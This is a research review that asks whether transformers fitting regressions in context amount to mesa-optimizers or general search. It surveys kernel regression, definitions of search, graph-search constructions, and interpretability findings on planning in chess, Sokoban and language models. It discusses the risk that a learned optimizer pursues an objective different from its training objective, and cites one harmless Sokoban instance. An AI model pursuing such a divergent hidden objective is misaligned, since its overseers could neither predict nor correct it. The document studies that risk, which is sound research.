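A single softmax attention head can compute kernel regression directly, without repeated steps to minimize an error. According to *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), Han and others showed that in-context learning approaches kernel regression as the number of examples grows, and they reconstructed language models' predictions from their attention weights with high accuracy.

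Kernel regression predicts a weighted average of the known outputs, so its prediction can't exceed the largest of them. Given the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), it can't predict more than 4 for an input of 3, although the line through the pairs gives 6. Kernel regression therefore can't fully explain a model that extends a trend beyond its examples. Vacareanu and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 consistently beat a method that averages the outputs of the nearest examples. These models must do something better than averaging the outputs of examples with similar raw inputs, though they could still be averaging the outputs of examples with similar internal representations, if those are more useful than the raw inputs.

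Researchers have traced the mechanism for some simpler numerical prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026) used sequences where no number repeats but the differences between neighbouring numbers eventually start to. To continue such a sequence, a model has to find where the latest difference occurred before, take the difference that came next, and add it to the last number.

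Llama 3.1-8B does this at least some of the time. Its average error was 4.3, and repeating the last number would give an error of about 5, so either it often failed or a few very large errors raised the average. Chowdhury and colleagues examined 100 sequences that it continued correctly. They then ran the model on a sequence containing only the number 100. When they transplanted into this run the activations from the position that stored the relevant difference in a correct run, along with the final position's query vectors, the model became more likely to predict 100 plus that difference. It had retrieved the difference, much as an induction head retrieves a word, and added it to 100.

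*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a similar case, with a rule instead of a stored number. The prompts used off-by-one addition, in which 1 + 1 is 3 and 2 + 2 is 5. Models inferred the extra "+1" from four examples. The researchers traced this effect to a few attention heads, which they call function-induction heads. In Llama-3 8B, these were only three of the 1,024 heads. The rule as a whole is unfamiliar, but it combines two familiar operations, ordinary addition and adding one.

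Neither task requires a model to fit a slope to scattered points, so the mechanism behind the regression results could be different. An undated blog post, *Interpreting In-Context Learning in Language Models*, describes a more direct test, which used probes trained on Llama-3-8B to look for signs of standard regression methods while the model fitted a nonlinear function. The probes didn't identify a particular method, and the post concluded that there was no clear evidence of mesa-optimization. This was a small, informal experiment, and the model might have used a method that the probes weren't designed to detect.

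Language models often use examples to select something they have already learned, so Premise 3 is false as a general account of in-context learning. It could still be true of numerical regression, where the best models are accurate enough that they could be running a fitting procedure.

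## What a regression solver lacks that general search needs

Premise 4 is that the optimization in small regression networks is general search, or grows into it. The word "optimizer" makes this premise seem easier to support than it is. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimizers because they search through possible parameters, and planning algorithms because they search through possible plans. A regression network runs something like a learning algorithm, but the worry about learned optimizers is mostly about planning.

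### Definitions of search

The 2019 definition requires only an internal search and an explicitly represented objective, so a program that can pursue only one objective on one kind of problem can meet it.

johnswentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, described something more demanding. General-purpose search takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. It doesn't have to solve every possible problem. The model for this is a person with a varied job, such as an organizer who has to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and later ship books abroad in time for Christmas.

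General search is retargetable, meaning it can pursue a different objective when only the representation of the objective changes. A route planner, for example, accepts any start and destination, so a new trip requires no new code. Retargetability also lets a search call itself on a subproblem. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, the planner can first use the same method to find a route to Sacramento.

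A system can meet this definition without listing complete plans and scoring each one. johnswentworth points out that people rarely plan that way. Someone who needs groceries may notice that time is the tightest constraint, pick a free hour, and then choose a store near the appointment before it. This rules out most possible trips without considering any of them individually.

In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) observe that most familiar search algorithms generate candidates, evaluate them, and use the results to narrow down the possibilities. Narrowing alone doesn't make an algorithm a search, since an image classifier also narrows a huge number of possible images down to one label. They also argue that a general-purpose search has to take its target as an input.

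These definitions give different verdicts on a thermostat, a regression network and a chess program:

| System | Searches for a high score on an explicit objective | Generates, evaluates and refines candidates | Takes a wide range of goals and returns a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No |
| Regression network | Disputed | Refines a single candidate, w | No |
| Tree search in chess | Yes | Yes | Only within chess |

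A thermostat compares the temperature with a set value and turns the heating on or off by a fixed rule. It doesn't search, because it never compares the results of turning the heating on with those of turning it off. But it is trivially retargetable, because turning the dial changes only the temperature it maintains. Retargetability is therefore only interesting when the range of possible goals is wide.

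A chess program with tree search generates its legal moves, the opponent's replies, and so on to some depth. It scores the resulting positions with an evaluation function and works backwards to the best move. The evaluation function is a separate component, so if a programmer replaces it with one that rewards losing pieces, the same search will play to lose them. This makes the program retargetable, but it isn't general, because it can't plan a trip to the grocery store.

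The regression network is harder to classify. Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained transformers mesa-optimizers because they learn a model by gradient descent during the forward pass. But the network holds only one candidate w at a time and never compares two, and according to NicholasKees and janus, people disagree about whether gradient descent counts as search. Each prompt poses a new problem, since different examples put the minimum at a different w, but the target is always a w that minimizes the error on the examples.

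Oliver Sourbut raised a similar case in a comment on johnswentworth's post, worrying that the post's definition of search might include solving least squares by inverting a matrix. Sourbut regards that as a powerful heuristic but not as search. On this view, the search-like part comes earlier, when someone notices what kind of problem it is, recalls that matrix inversion might solve it, and judges whether it will. A network trained only on regression problems can skip these steps because every prompt calls for the same method.

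### An argument about hard-wired objectives

Readers of *Paper*, the 2022 LessWrong summary of von Oswald and colleagues' first results, had already argued in the comments about whether such a network is an optimizer. The exchange began with davidad's claim that mesa-optimizers are real in practice.

Another commenter accepted that the networks run an internal optimization process but thought this mattered little, because the danger of an optimizer depends on its objective. In the commenter's view, an optimizer might seek power if it predicts and scores the real-world consequences of its outputs, but most functions are safe to optimize. For example, a model that internally minimizes (x² − 2)² would just find the square root of 2.

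LawrenceC, who wrote the summary, replied that the 2019 definition doesn't mention consequences. If it required them, the gradient descent that trains neural networks would, oddly, no longer count as an optimizer. LawrenceC agreed that the small networks were not power-seeking agents, and that the paper was not direct evidence for such agents except to someone who had thought neural networks couldn't run any optimizer.

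The commenter nostalgebraist argued that the networks fail even the 2019 definition because they contain no explicit objective. Each regression network computes one particular function, which happens to be the derivative of another. It cannot differentiate any function it receives, so nobody could retarget it to a different loss.

No prompt will make the linear attention layer switch from gradient steps on the squared error to steps on the absolute error. Let r = y − w·x be the error on one example. A gradient step on ½r² adds a multiple of r x to w, while a step on |r| adds a multiple of sign(r) x, where sign(r) is 1 or −1. For the (x, y) pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the step on the squared error is proportional to 2×1 + 4×2 = 10 at w = 0 and to 5 at w = 1. The step on the absolute error is proportional to 1 + 2 = 3 in both cases. The layer can only multiply and add, so computing the sign would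 require a different layer.

nostalgebraist therefore argued that the networks implement one fixed procedure, gradient descent on squared error, rather than a general form of gradient descent that they then apply to squared error. nostalgebraist called the label "optimizer" vacuous for a system that can't change objectives, because every program maximizes some function, such as one that is highest when the program does whatever it does. Hubinger and colleagues had made a similar point about behaviour, noting that a bottle cap perfectly optimizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

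nostalgebraist is right that these networks can't be retargeted, but it is less clear whether they fail the 2019 definition. In the stacked construction, each layer passes on the remaining errors y − w·x, so the network represents something close to the objective, although it never squares the errors and adds them up. A programmer can also train a neural network with a hand-written gradient formula and never compute the loss, and it would be strange to say that this training is not optimization.

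LawrenceC found the retargetability requirement sensible and added a link to nostalgebraist's comment to the summary. LawrenceC then asked whether it would be enough for a transformer to switch between squared error, absolute error and the largest single error depending on the prompt. If someone had to change a parameter inside the network to switch the loss, LawrenceC also asked, how much could they change before it became a new circuit?

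The answer depends on how the network switches between losses. Suppose every input is 1 and the targets are 0, 1 and 8, so that w is an estimate of a typical target. The squared error is smallest at the mean, 3, the absolute error at the median, 1, and the largest single error at the midpoint of the range, 4. A network could get all of these right with three separate circuits and a switch, or with one shared circuit that computes the gradient from a description of the loss.

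An unfamiliar loss, such as the sum of the fourth powers of the errors, would help tell these networks apart. This loss is smallest at about 3.8. The shared circuit could find that value from a description of the loss, but the network with three fixed circuits has no circuit that computes it. LawrenceC suspected that there is no clear cutoff between retargeting a circuit and replacing it. That seems right, but researchers can still measure how many new objectives a system can pursue while the rest of it stays the same.

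A network with the shared circuit would answer nostalgebraist's objection but not the objection about consequences, because it would still return a number that fits some data. A commenter in the thread conceded that the networks in the existing results optimize only how well an internal model fits the examples. That supports the weak version of the argument but leaves open whether networks would learn an optimizer that evaluates consequences.

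### Why small steps work for regression

Regression is an unusually easy kind of optimization. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the squared error is

L(w) = ½[(2 − w)² + (4 − 2w)²] = 2.5 (2 − w)²

which is a bowl with its lowest point at w = 2. For a linear model the squared error is always convex, in any number of dimensions. This means that for any two points a and b, and any λ between 0 and 1,

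L(λa + (1 − λ)b) ≤ λ L(a) + (1 − λ) L(b)

A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Any local minimum of a convex function is also its lowest value, so a search that only goes downhill can't get stuck in a worse minimum.

With a step size of 0.1, the error falls from 10 to 2.5, 0.625 and 0.156. As long as the steps are not too large, each one improves the answer, so a network that runs out of layers still has a usable approximation. A simple formula gives the direction of every step without any guessing. The network also doesn't need to store earlier values of w, because it never returns to them.

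Planning usually has none of these advantages. A plan of 10 moves with 3 options each has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences. NicholasKees and janus count a choice among 2^N candidates as N bits of optimization, so picking the right sequence takes about 16 bits. Suppose that only one sequence reaches the goal and that the reward comes at the end. A sequence with nine correct moves then gets the same reward as a sequence with none, so there is no gradient to follow. This is the main difficulty, rather than the size of the space, since w can also take infinitely many values in regression. Trying sequences in random order would take 29,525 attempts on average, and every additional move triples the number of sequences.

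Most real problems have more structure than this. If a planner finds that a possible first move leads to a dead end, it can discard all 19,683 sequences that begin with that move. To do so, it has to recognize and remember the dead end. Gradient descent on a regression problem does neither.

### A route that starts in the wrong direction

Always taking the best-looking step can fail even on a very small graph. Here the task is to get from S to G, and the best-looking step is the one that ends closest to G in a straight line.

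| Place | Straight-line distance to G | Connections lead to |
|---|---|---|
| S | 5 | A and B |
| A | 2 | C |
| B | 6 | D |
| C | 1 | nowhere |
| D | 3 | G |

From S, the greedy rule selects A, which is 2 away from G, over B, which is 6 away. It then moves to C, which is 1 away, and gets stuck. The distance fell at every step, from 5 to 2 to 1, as the error did in the regression example. The only route to the goal is S, B, D, G, and its first step increases the distance from 5 to 6. Smaller steps or more precise arithmetic would not help.

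The straight-line distance is still a sensible guide. johnswentworth uses it to illustrate problem relaxation, a general way of producing heuristics. A planner ignores some of the constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses that solution as a guide to the full problem. If the planner ignores the walls of a maze, for instance, the shortest path is a straight line. The standard route-finding algorithm A* can use this estimate, but it also keeps a list of places it has yet to explore, so it would turn to B after C.

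Depth-first search doesn't need distances. It backtracks when it gets stuck, and revisits places only when backtracking. If it tries A before B, it goes through S, A, C, A, S, B, D and G.

All of these methods use a model of the world to predict where a move leads. In the example, the model is the list of connections, and in chess it is the rules, but for most practical goals a network would have to learn one. A regression network doesn't need to predict the result of any action. A planner also has to generate candidates, which may be single moves, partial plans or constraints, while in regression the gradient formula gives the next w.

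Evaluation is also harder in general search than in regression. The regression error is available at every step, but a planner may have to judge a position whose outcome is many moves away. The planner also needs to remember which branches it has rejected, or it may keep returning to them indefinitely.

A learned planner might do all of this in a form that a programmer wouldn't recognize. NicholasKees and janus point out that master chess players remember real positions well because they group pieces into chunks, such as a common arrangement of pawns, and that they lose this advantage on random boards. A network could likewise search over its own compressed concepts, or over threats and constraints, without representing a complete plan. The absence of complete candidate plans in a network's activations would therefore be weak evidence that it doesn't search.

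### Graph search in a fixed number of layers

NicholasKees and janus also gave reasons to doubt that a transformer could search within one forward pass. One is the limit on consecutive steps. Another is that the layers don't share weights, so a network that evaluates positions at five stages of a search has to learn the evaluation function five times. More recent theory suggests that the step limit is less severe than it sounds, at least for finding routes.

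In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) studied prompts that list the one-way connections of a graph, followed by a target node and a starting node. The transformer outputs one node per forward pass, including the nodes it backtracks through. Their computer-checked proofs show that two layers are enough for exact depth-first search.

The first layer joins neighbouring tokens, so that the end of each connection also carries its starting point. This is the same token binding that the regression networks learned. The second layer uses two attention heads:

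- The forward head finds the connections that leave the current place. It raises the scores of the places they lead to, and cancels the score of every place already in the written trace.
- The backtracking head finds the place from which the search first reached the current one, and gives it a lower score than an unvisited place would get.

The network therefore backtracks only when it has nowhere new to go. In the example, once the network has written S, A and C, the forward head has no way out of C to follow, so the network writes A. The only connection from A leads to C, which is already in the trace, so the network writes S. At S, the trace cancels A, so the network writes B.

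Both heads in the second layer use attention without softmax, so very similar components can run a gradient step or a search with backtracking. But the search depends on the written trace as its memory. A graph with N places has 2^N possible sets of visited places, and an exact search has to tell them apart. The network reads the visited places from the trace before each move, so most of the search happens through the written trace, and a single forward pass only chooses the next step.

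Ma and Sojoudi also proved that for a single layer to do this task on densely connected graphs, the product of its number of heads, vector length and numerical precision has to grow at least in proportion to N². With two layers, growth in proportion to N log N is enough.

Additional layers allow the network to look ahead within a forward pass. Under what Ma and Sojoudi call L-look-ahead search, the network first checks whether any unvisited neighbour is at most L − 1 moves from the target. If so, it goes to such a neighbour, and otherwise it follows the ordinary depth-first rule. They constructed a network with k layers, for every k of at least 3, that does this with

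L = 1 + 2^(k−3)

The horizon grows so quickly because the network merges reachability results it has already computed. For each end of every connection, the second layer records which places are reachable within one move. Each of the next k − 3 layers looks up the records of all the places reached so far and combines them, which doubles the distance covered. The final layer uses the result to choose a move.

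| Layers | Look-ahead L |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 9 |
| 12 | 513 |

In the example graph, B is two moves from G, so recognizing B from S takes L = 3. A network with four layers would go straight to B. One with three layers would find no neighbour of S within one move of G, so it would fall back on the depth-first rule and take the detour through A and C if A comes first in its order.

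These look-ahead networks have hand-chosen weights. Unlike GPT-style language models, they use attention without a causal mask, and their vectors must get longer as the graph grows. The look-ahead only tests whether the target is within range. It doesn't pick the shortest route, and by itself it doesn't guarantee an exponentially faster search in the worst case.

The look-ahead network computes in parallel which places are within range and checks whether the target is among them, rather than trying routes one at a time and rejecting the bad ones. Even so, it comes closer to general search than the regression networks do, because the target is an input, so changing one token in the prompt makes the same network look for a different place. Its range of goals is still very narrow, since it can only look for a given place on a map that the prompt supplies.

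Ma and Sojoudi proved a more limited result about training. They trained only the two-layer network, without look-ahead. They fixed its first layer and trained only the part of the second layer that determines which positions attend to each other, starting from conveniently symmetrical weights. All the training graphs had the same shape, a short path leading to a hub with several dead ends, and differed only in their labels. The training texts were depth-first searches that went into each dead end and backed out.

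Under these conditions, training produces a network that can perform depth-first search on any directed graph with the same number of places, including graphs with loops. In simulations with 16 places, the network eventually chose valid moves in all 64,325 test situations, which came from 300 random graphs. It generalized much better than most of the regression networks, but the researchers had left it little else to learn. It also imitated searches in its training data, so, like the regression networks that Liu and colleagues trained on exact gradients, it can't show that a network would discover the algorithm without being given the steps.

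Some experimental evidence suggests that training can produce the look-ahead mechanism too, although it comes from a 2024 paper titled *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. According to Ma and Sojoudi, the paper, by Saparov and others, found that small transformers trained to find paths in graphs without loops keep, for each place, a set of the places reachable from it. These sets grow exponentially with depth, much as in the construction.

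In theory, ten layers are enough to look 129 moves ahead, but GPT-5.4 managed at most seven in Xu and colleagues' tests without written reasoning. The comparison is rough because the tasks and architectures differ, but it suggests that search inside a forward pass is limited less by the number of layers than by whether the model learns in training to use them for search.

### When planning becomes regression

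The contrast between regression and planning is not absolute, because some planning problems become regressions when someone writes them differently. In the example graph, imagine sending one unit of traffic from S to G, and let f_SA be the amount that uses the connection from S to A, and so on. One unit has to leave S and one has to arrive at G. Everywhere else, whatever comes in has to go out again:

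- at S: f_SA + f_SB = 1
- at A: f_SA = f_AC
- at B: f_SB = f_BD
- at C: f_AC = 0
- at D: f_BD = f_DG
- at G: f_DG = 1

The sum of the squared violations of these equations is convex, and it is zero only if f_SB, f_BD and f_DG are 1 and the other two are 0, which is the route S, B, D, G. Ordinary least squares therefore solves the problem that the greedy rule failed on. It does so without backtracking, because it solves the equations together and the dead end at C therefore affects the choice at S. This is a relaxation in johnswentworth's sense, because it drops the constraint that a traveller either uses a connection or doesn't.

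A regression network could solve these equations, but something else would have to derive them from the map and the goal. The relaxed answer also may not be a plan. If there is also a shorter route from S to G through another place, E, any mixture of the two routes satisfies the equations. Gradient descent starting from zero then sends 40% of the traffic through B and 60% through E. Choosing the route with more traffic is easy here. In harder problems, such as fitting many errands into one afternoon, a mixture may not correspond to any workable plan, and turning it into one can require a search.

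The equations also need one unknown for every connection, so the method works well only if the problem has a compact map. If a plan has 10 moves with 3 options each, and different moves never lead to the same situation, there are 88,572 connections, more than the number of complete plans.

Iterative refinement links regression and general search more directly. NicholasKees and janus mention signs that transformers form candidate answers in early layers and improve them in later ones, as a stack of gradient steps does. Hubinger and colleagues cite Universal Planning Networks, which plan by gradient descent. Such a network guesses a series of actions, predicts the outcome with a learned world model, and adjusts the actions to bring the predicted outcome closer to the goal. Its designers built in the gradient steps. But recurrent networks had already learned optimization algorithms by 2019,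 so Hubinger and colleagues thought training might be able to produce an entire agent of this kind.

The most plausible way to get from regression to planning is to replace w with the actions and the product w·x with a model of the world, while keeping the same loop of gradient steps. These replacements create most of the difficulty. The simple formula for the gradient of squared error no longer works, because the gradient has to pass backwards through the model of the world. The error is also generally no longer convex, so small steps can end in a poor plan that no small change improves.

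Premise 4 is therefore false if it means that fitting a regression is already general search. Whether regression fitting develops into general search is still open, but the regression results are evidence only that training can produce the refinement loop. They can't show that training would also produce a model of the world or a way out of dead ends, because a network can solve every regression problem without either.

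## What has been found of planning inside larger networks

In a small network that plays a puzzle game, researchers have found part of a world model and a way of backing out of dead ends. They have also found look-ahead in a chess network and planning over a few words in language models. These findings are more direct evidence about internal search than any regression result.

The findings support claims of different strength. A network may *represent* a future output, meaning that a probe can read it from the activations. The representation may also *cause* that output, so that changing the representation changes the output. Or the network may generate several alternatives and *compare* them, which is the core of search. Representation alone is weak evidence of planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that only ever outputs 0,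 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its later outputs even though the model has nothing to plan.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the tree search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token. With one forward pass per position, it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

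Jenner and colleagues used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a smaller version of it does not, so simple rules of thumb were unlikely to be enough to solve them. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight, Black has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate. They count each player's turn as a move, so the rook's move is the third.

Their main method was activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. They changed each position slightly, in a way that strongly affected the network's choice, and ran the network on the changed position. Then they copied the activations for a single square from that run into a run on the original position. Copying the activations for the third move's destination square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart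 from the changed square and the square of the first move, the next most important square had an average effect of only 0.55.

Jenner and colleagues also found that one attention head often carries this information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. The network computes about 1.5 million attention weights for each position, yet setting one of this head's weights to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads attend between squares that are a knight, bishop or rook move apart. They seem to compute what a piece could do from a square it has not reached yet, which is a small part of a world model.

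A probe predicted the third move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. So the network represents a future move, and that representation affects its present choice. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examines whether a chess network compares alternative lines of play. Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which the network gave two first moves a probability of about one half each. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, as expected if the network compares the two. But the probabilities have to add up to one, so anything that weakens one line favours the other, even if the network only recognizes two familiar patterns without comparing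 them. Cruz says that the experiments can't settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

Cruz also found weak signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, which is the player's fourth. Strangely for a search, the squares of the opponent's replies had no significant direct effect unless the player's own moves used the same squares. Probes found some information about these replies, so the network may use it less directly.

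### Right answers that later layers discard

The look-ahead doesn't always determine which move the network plays. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose after each layer if the remaining layers added nothing. They found thousands of puzzles in which the network would have chosen the right move at a middle layer but ended up choosing a wrong one.

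Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests for look-ahead on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and found the mechanism working much as usual. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of them, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. When they adjusted the activations to counter a preference for safe play, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Look-ahead is therefore one influence on the network's choice, and learned habits can outweigh it.

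The chess network's layer-by-layer results also look very little like gradient descent on a regression problem, where each step brings the same answer closer to the target. In one puzzle the network first ranked queen moves highest, then captures, then checks, then a quiet rook move, and only at the end the winning sacrifice. Its ranking of the possible moves had almost nothing in common with the final ranking until the last few layers. Its playing strength was about 1,000 rating points after six layers, only about 1,100 after twelve, and about 2,270 after all fifteen. Jenner and colleagues likewise call in-context regression "algorithmically quite distinct" from look-ahead.

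The training data also favoured look-ahead unusually strongly. The network learned to predict how often a tree search had visited each move, so its training target was the result of an explicit search. The data didn't include the steps of that search, so the network had to learn its own way to approximate the result. Text from the internet rarely comes with a target produced by search.

None of these experiments gave the network a different goal. Sandmann and colleagues changed only the balance between caution and aggression. Nothing suggests that the network has a separate, replaceable component for its goal, like the evaluation function of an ordinary chess program.

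### Plans in a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reverse-engineered a recurrent network that had learned Sokoban by trial and error, from rewards alone. The network had no built-in search or model of the game. According to *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, their slides for the 2026 ICLR conference, it has 1.28 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as the chess network.

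Its memory has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid out like the board. In the channels that hold the plan, a high value on a square means a box or the player will later move from that square in a particular direction. Anyone who knows which channel stands for which direction can read the plan without a probe.

When Taufeeque and colleagues erased what these 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. They also edited the channels for box movements to make the network take a different next move, and succeeded in 86.3% of cases.

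The weights explain much of how a plan comes about:

- Short pieces of path appear next to the boxes and the targets. They grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, roughly a square at a time. The weights that extend them encode where a push in each direction takes a box, which is part of a model of the game.
- If a piece of path runs into a wall, a negative value appears there and spreads back along the path. This erases the last few squares and lets another route grow.
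- If two routes cross the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

The researchers tested the last two mechanisms by disabling them. When they made the negative values at a wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. On a level with two equally good routes, both were active at first, but soon only one was. After they cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

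This is the clearest case of a network that learned to generate alternatives and select among them. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it proof that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They contrast it with transformers that reduce a regression error in context, which they don't consider agentic behaviour. They found the same structures in four more networks trained from different random starting points.

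This process somewhat resembles in-context gradient descent, because the network repeatedly applies the same weights to improve a draft plan. The network solves 4.7% more levels if it processes the starting position ten times before it moves. It even learned to walk in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute. But regression has no equivalent of the competition between directions, which turns a mixture of two routes into a single route that the player can follow. Least squares can leave the mixture unresolved, as in the traffic example.

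The network can plan for any arrangement of boxes and targets, since these are part of its input. Its preferences among routes are harder to change, but Taufeeque and colleagues got it to choose a longer route over a shorter one by giving it two partial routes, 7 and 13 squares long, that each lacked two squares. The training reward subtracts a little for every step, so it favours the shorter route. The network normally takes short routes only because they connect first. This is a harmless example of what Hubinger and colleagues worried about, an objective that differs from the one used in training.

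The network was trained only on levels of 10 × 10 squares, but with some of its weights multiplied by 1.2, it solved winding levels of 25 × 25. Whatever the researchers changed, it only ever planned how to move boxes, so this is still not general search. The network also spreads its planning over more than one forward pass, running through nine layers of computation per move and keeping its draft plan in memory from one move to the next.

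### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Planning is harder to test in language models because they have no board on which a future move has its own square. Rhyming poetry is a good substitute, since the last word of a line has to fit a sound already fixed. According to Hanna and Ameisen, Lindsey and others used it in 2025 to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

The researchers broke the model's activations into features, which are patterns that tend to appear with one recognizable concept. In their main example, the first line of a couplet ends in "grab it" and the model's second line ends in "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

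They then injected features for unrelated words at the line break in 25 poems. The model ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases, and usually wrote the rest of the line so that the word made sense. The planned word therefore shapes the words that come before it. Planned words turned up in only about half of the poems, so either the model did not always plan this way or the method did not always detect it.

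The model had two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", active at once, which is a step towards comparing alternatives. But there is no evidence that it tried out a line for each word and kept the better one. Their sound made both words candidates, and one may simply have been more strongly activated than the other. Nothing in this process looks like repeated steps that reduce an error on examples.

### How planning grows with size in Qwen-3

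Hanna and Ameisen used these findings to define latent planning by two conditions. First, the model must have an internal representation of a future word or concept that causes it to produce that word or concept later, which they call forward planning. Second, the same representation must cause the model to produce a context in which the word fits, which they call backward planning.

The second condition excludes many cases that look like planning. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and it may need this representation to name the city. But it would write "is" for any capital, so the representation doesn't influence the words that lead up to "Austin".

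A simple test of planning is the choice between "a" and "an". To complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to select the noun before it writes the article. The LessWrong post *tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes the same behavior in Claude, which answers a question about people who study the stars with "An astronomer". The post calls this "very, very small scale planning".

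Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All of them wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Only the largest did as well on "an", and the two smallest always wrote "a". The mid-sized models often failed to write "an" even though they had features for the right noun. When Hanna and Ameisen multiplied these features by five, the probability of "an" rose sharply.

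The features for "accountant" promote "an" largely through other features, so the model does take an intermediate step. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by strengthening the noun's features while holding all other features fixed, and most of the effect on the article disappeared. This counts against the idea that the two words just go together and any activation for the noun directly promotes the article.

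When writing couplets, however, the 14-billion-parameter model produced most of the second line without preparing for the rhyme, though it rhymed about 60% of the time. Near the end of the line, it used attention to retrieve the sound it needed from the end of the first line. This is closer to how an induction head retrieves a word than to any kind of optimization.

When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those of another sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases. This meets the first condition. To test the second, they removed the last word from both the new and the original lines, then let the model finish each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model reached the new rhyme about equally often from either, so the changes in the new lines had not prepared for the new ending.

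Hanna and Ameisen did find a few features in the larger models that prepare short phrases, such as a feature for "night" that is active before the model writes "in the night". They conclude that the models learn to plan separately for each kind of task, starting with common and easy ones, and have no single planning mechanism. That counts against general search in models of this size, because a general search would use the same mechanism for articles and rhymes.

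### Where a plan is stored, and whether the model uses it

Claude 3.5 Haiku stored its planned words at the line break, but the Qwen-3 models mostly did not. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for such storage in three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. They used probes to test whether the line break contains information about the coming rhyme, and activation patching to test whether the model relies on that information.

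In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the rhyming word better from the line break than from the word after it. But the models differed in their response to patching, in which Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with another rhyme. This changed the rhyme in up to 63% of the samples in Google's Gemma-3-27B. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because these models still relied on the last word of the first line.

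Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B thus represent the rhyme in a place where the representation has almost no effect, so probes alone would have been misleading. The result for Gemma is imprecise because it comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a 95% interval from 48% to 78%. Most of the effect passes through five attention heads, which carry information from the last word of the first line to the line break. They may carry only the sound that the next line has to match, and a model can store that constraint without having chosen a word.

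Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma. Ma and Rui also cite earlier work by Maar and others, who found that most open models with up to 30 billion parameters keep relying on the last word.

Early plans may also change as a model writes. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) asked two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters for 60 random guesses of people's heights. They tried to predict later guesses from activations eight tokens earlier. The predictions were poor at the start of a sequence and became very good towards the end. Yan and colleagues think a model is less certain how to continue a text written by people than one it has written itself, so its plan keeps shifting until it has written enough of the text.

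Another experiment fits this explanation. The Llama model was given 64 numbers drawn at random around an average of 10 and asked to continue. The first number it generated averaged −1.9. When it saw only the 64 numbers it had generated, instead of the original ones, its next number averaged 9.4.

However, the first experiment is weak evidence of planning. Yan and colleagues never changed the activations, so they can't tell whether these cause the later guesses. The models always chose the most likely token, and such a sequence may settle into a predictable pattern, like the even numbers in Hanna and Ameisen's example. Each prediction also used thousands of activation values but only 69 sequences, which makes a good fit easier to get. If Yan and colleagues are right, a plan that a probe finds early in a text may be a poor guide to how the text will end.

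The evidence for each claim is uneven across the networks:

| Network and task | Represents a future output | Representation causes the output | Compares alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, chess puzzles | Yes | Yes | Some evidence |
| Sokoban network | Yes | Yes | Yes, among routes |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, couplets | Yes, in about half of the poems | Yes | Two candidates active, comparison not shown |
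| Qwen-3 14B, "a" or "an" | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
| Gemma-3-27B, couplets | Yes, at least the rhyme | Yes | Not shown |
| Llama-3.1-70B, couplets | Yes, at the line break | Not from the line break | Not shown |

### What frontier models do without writing

None of these language models is a frontier model by the standards of late 2026. The trend in Qwen-3 suggests that larger models plan more, but the Llama result is a reason not to assume that the trend continues. Behavioural tests are available for stronger models, but they measure only what a model can do and don't reveal how it does it.

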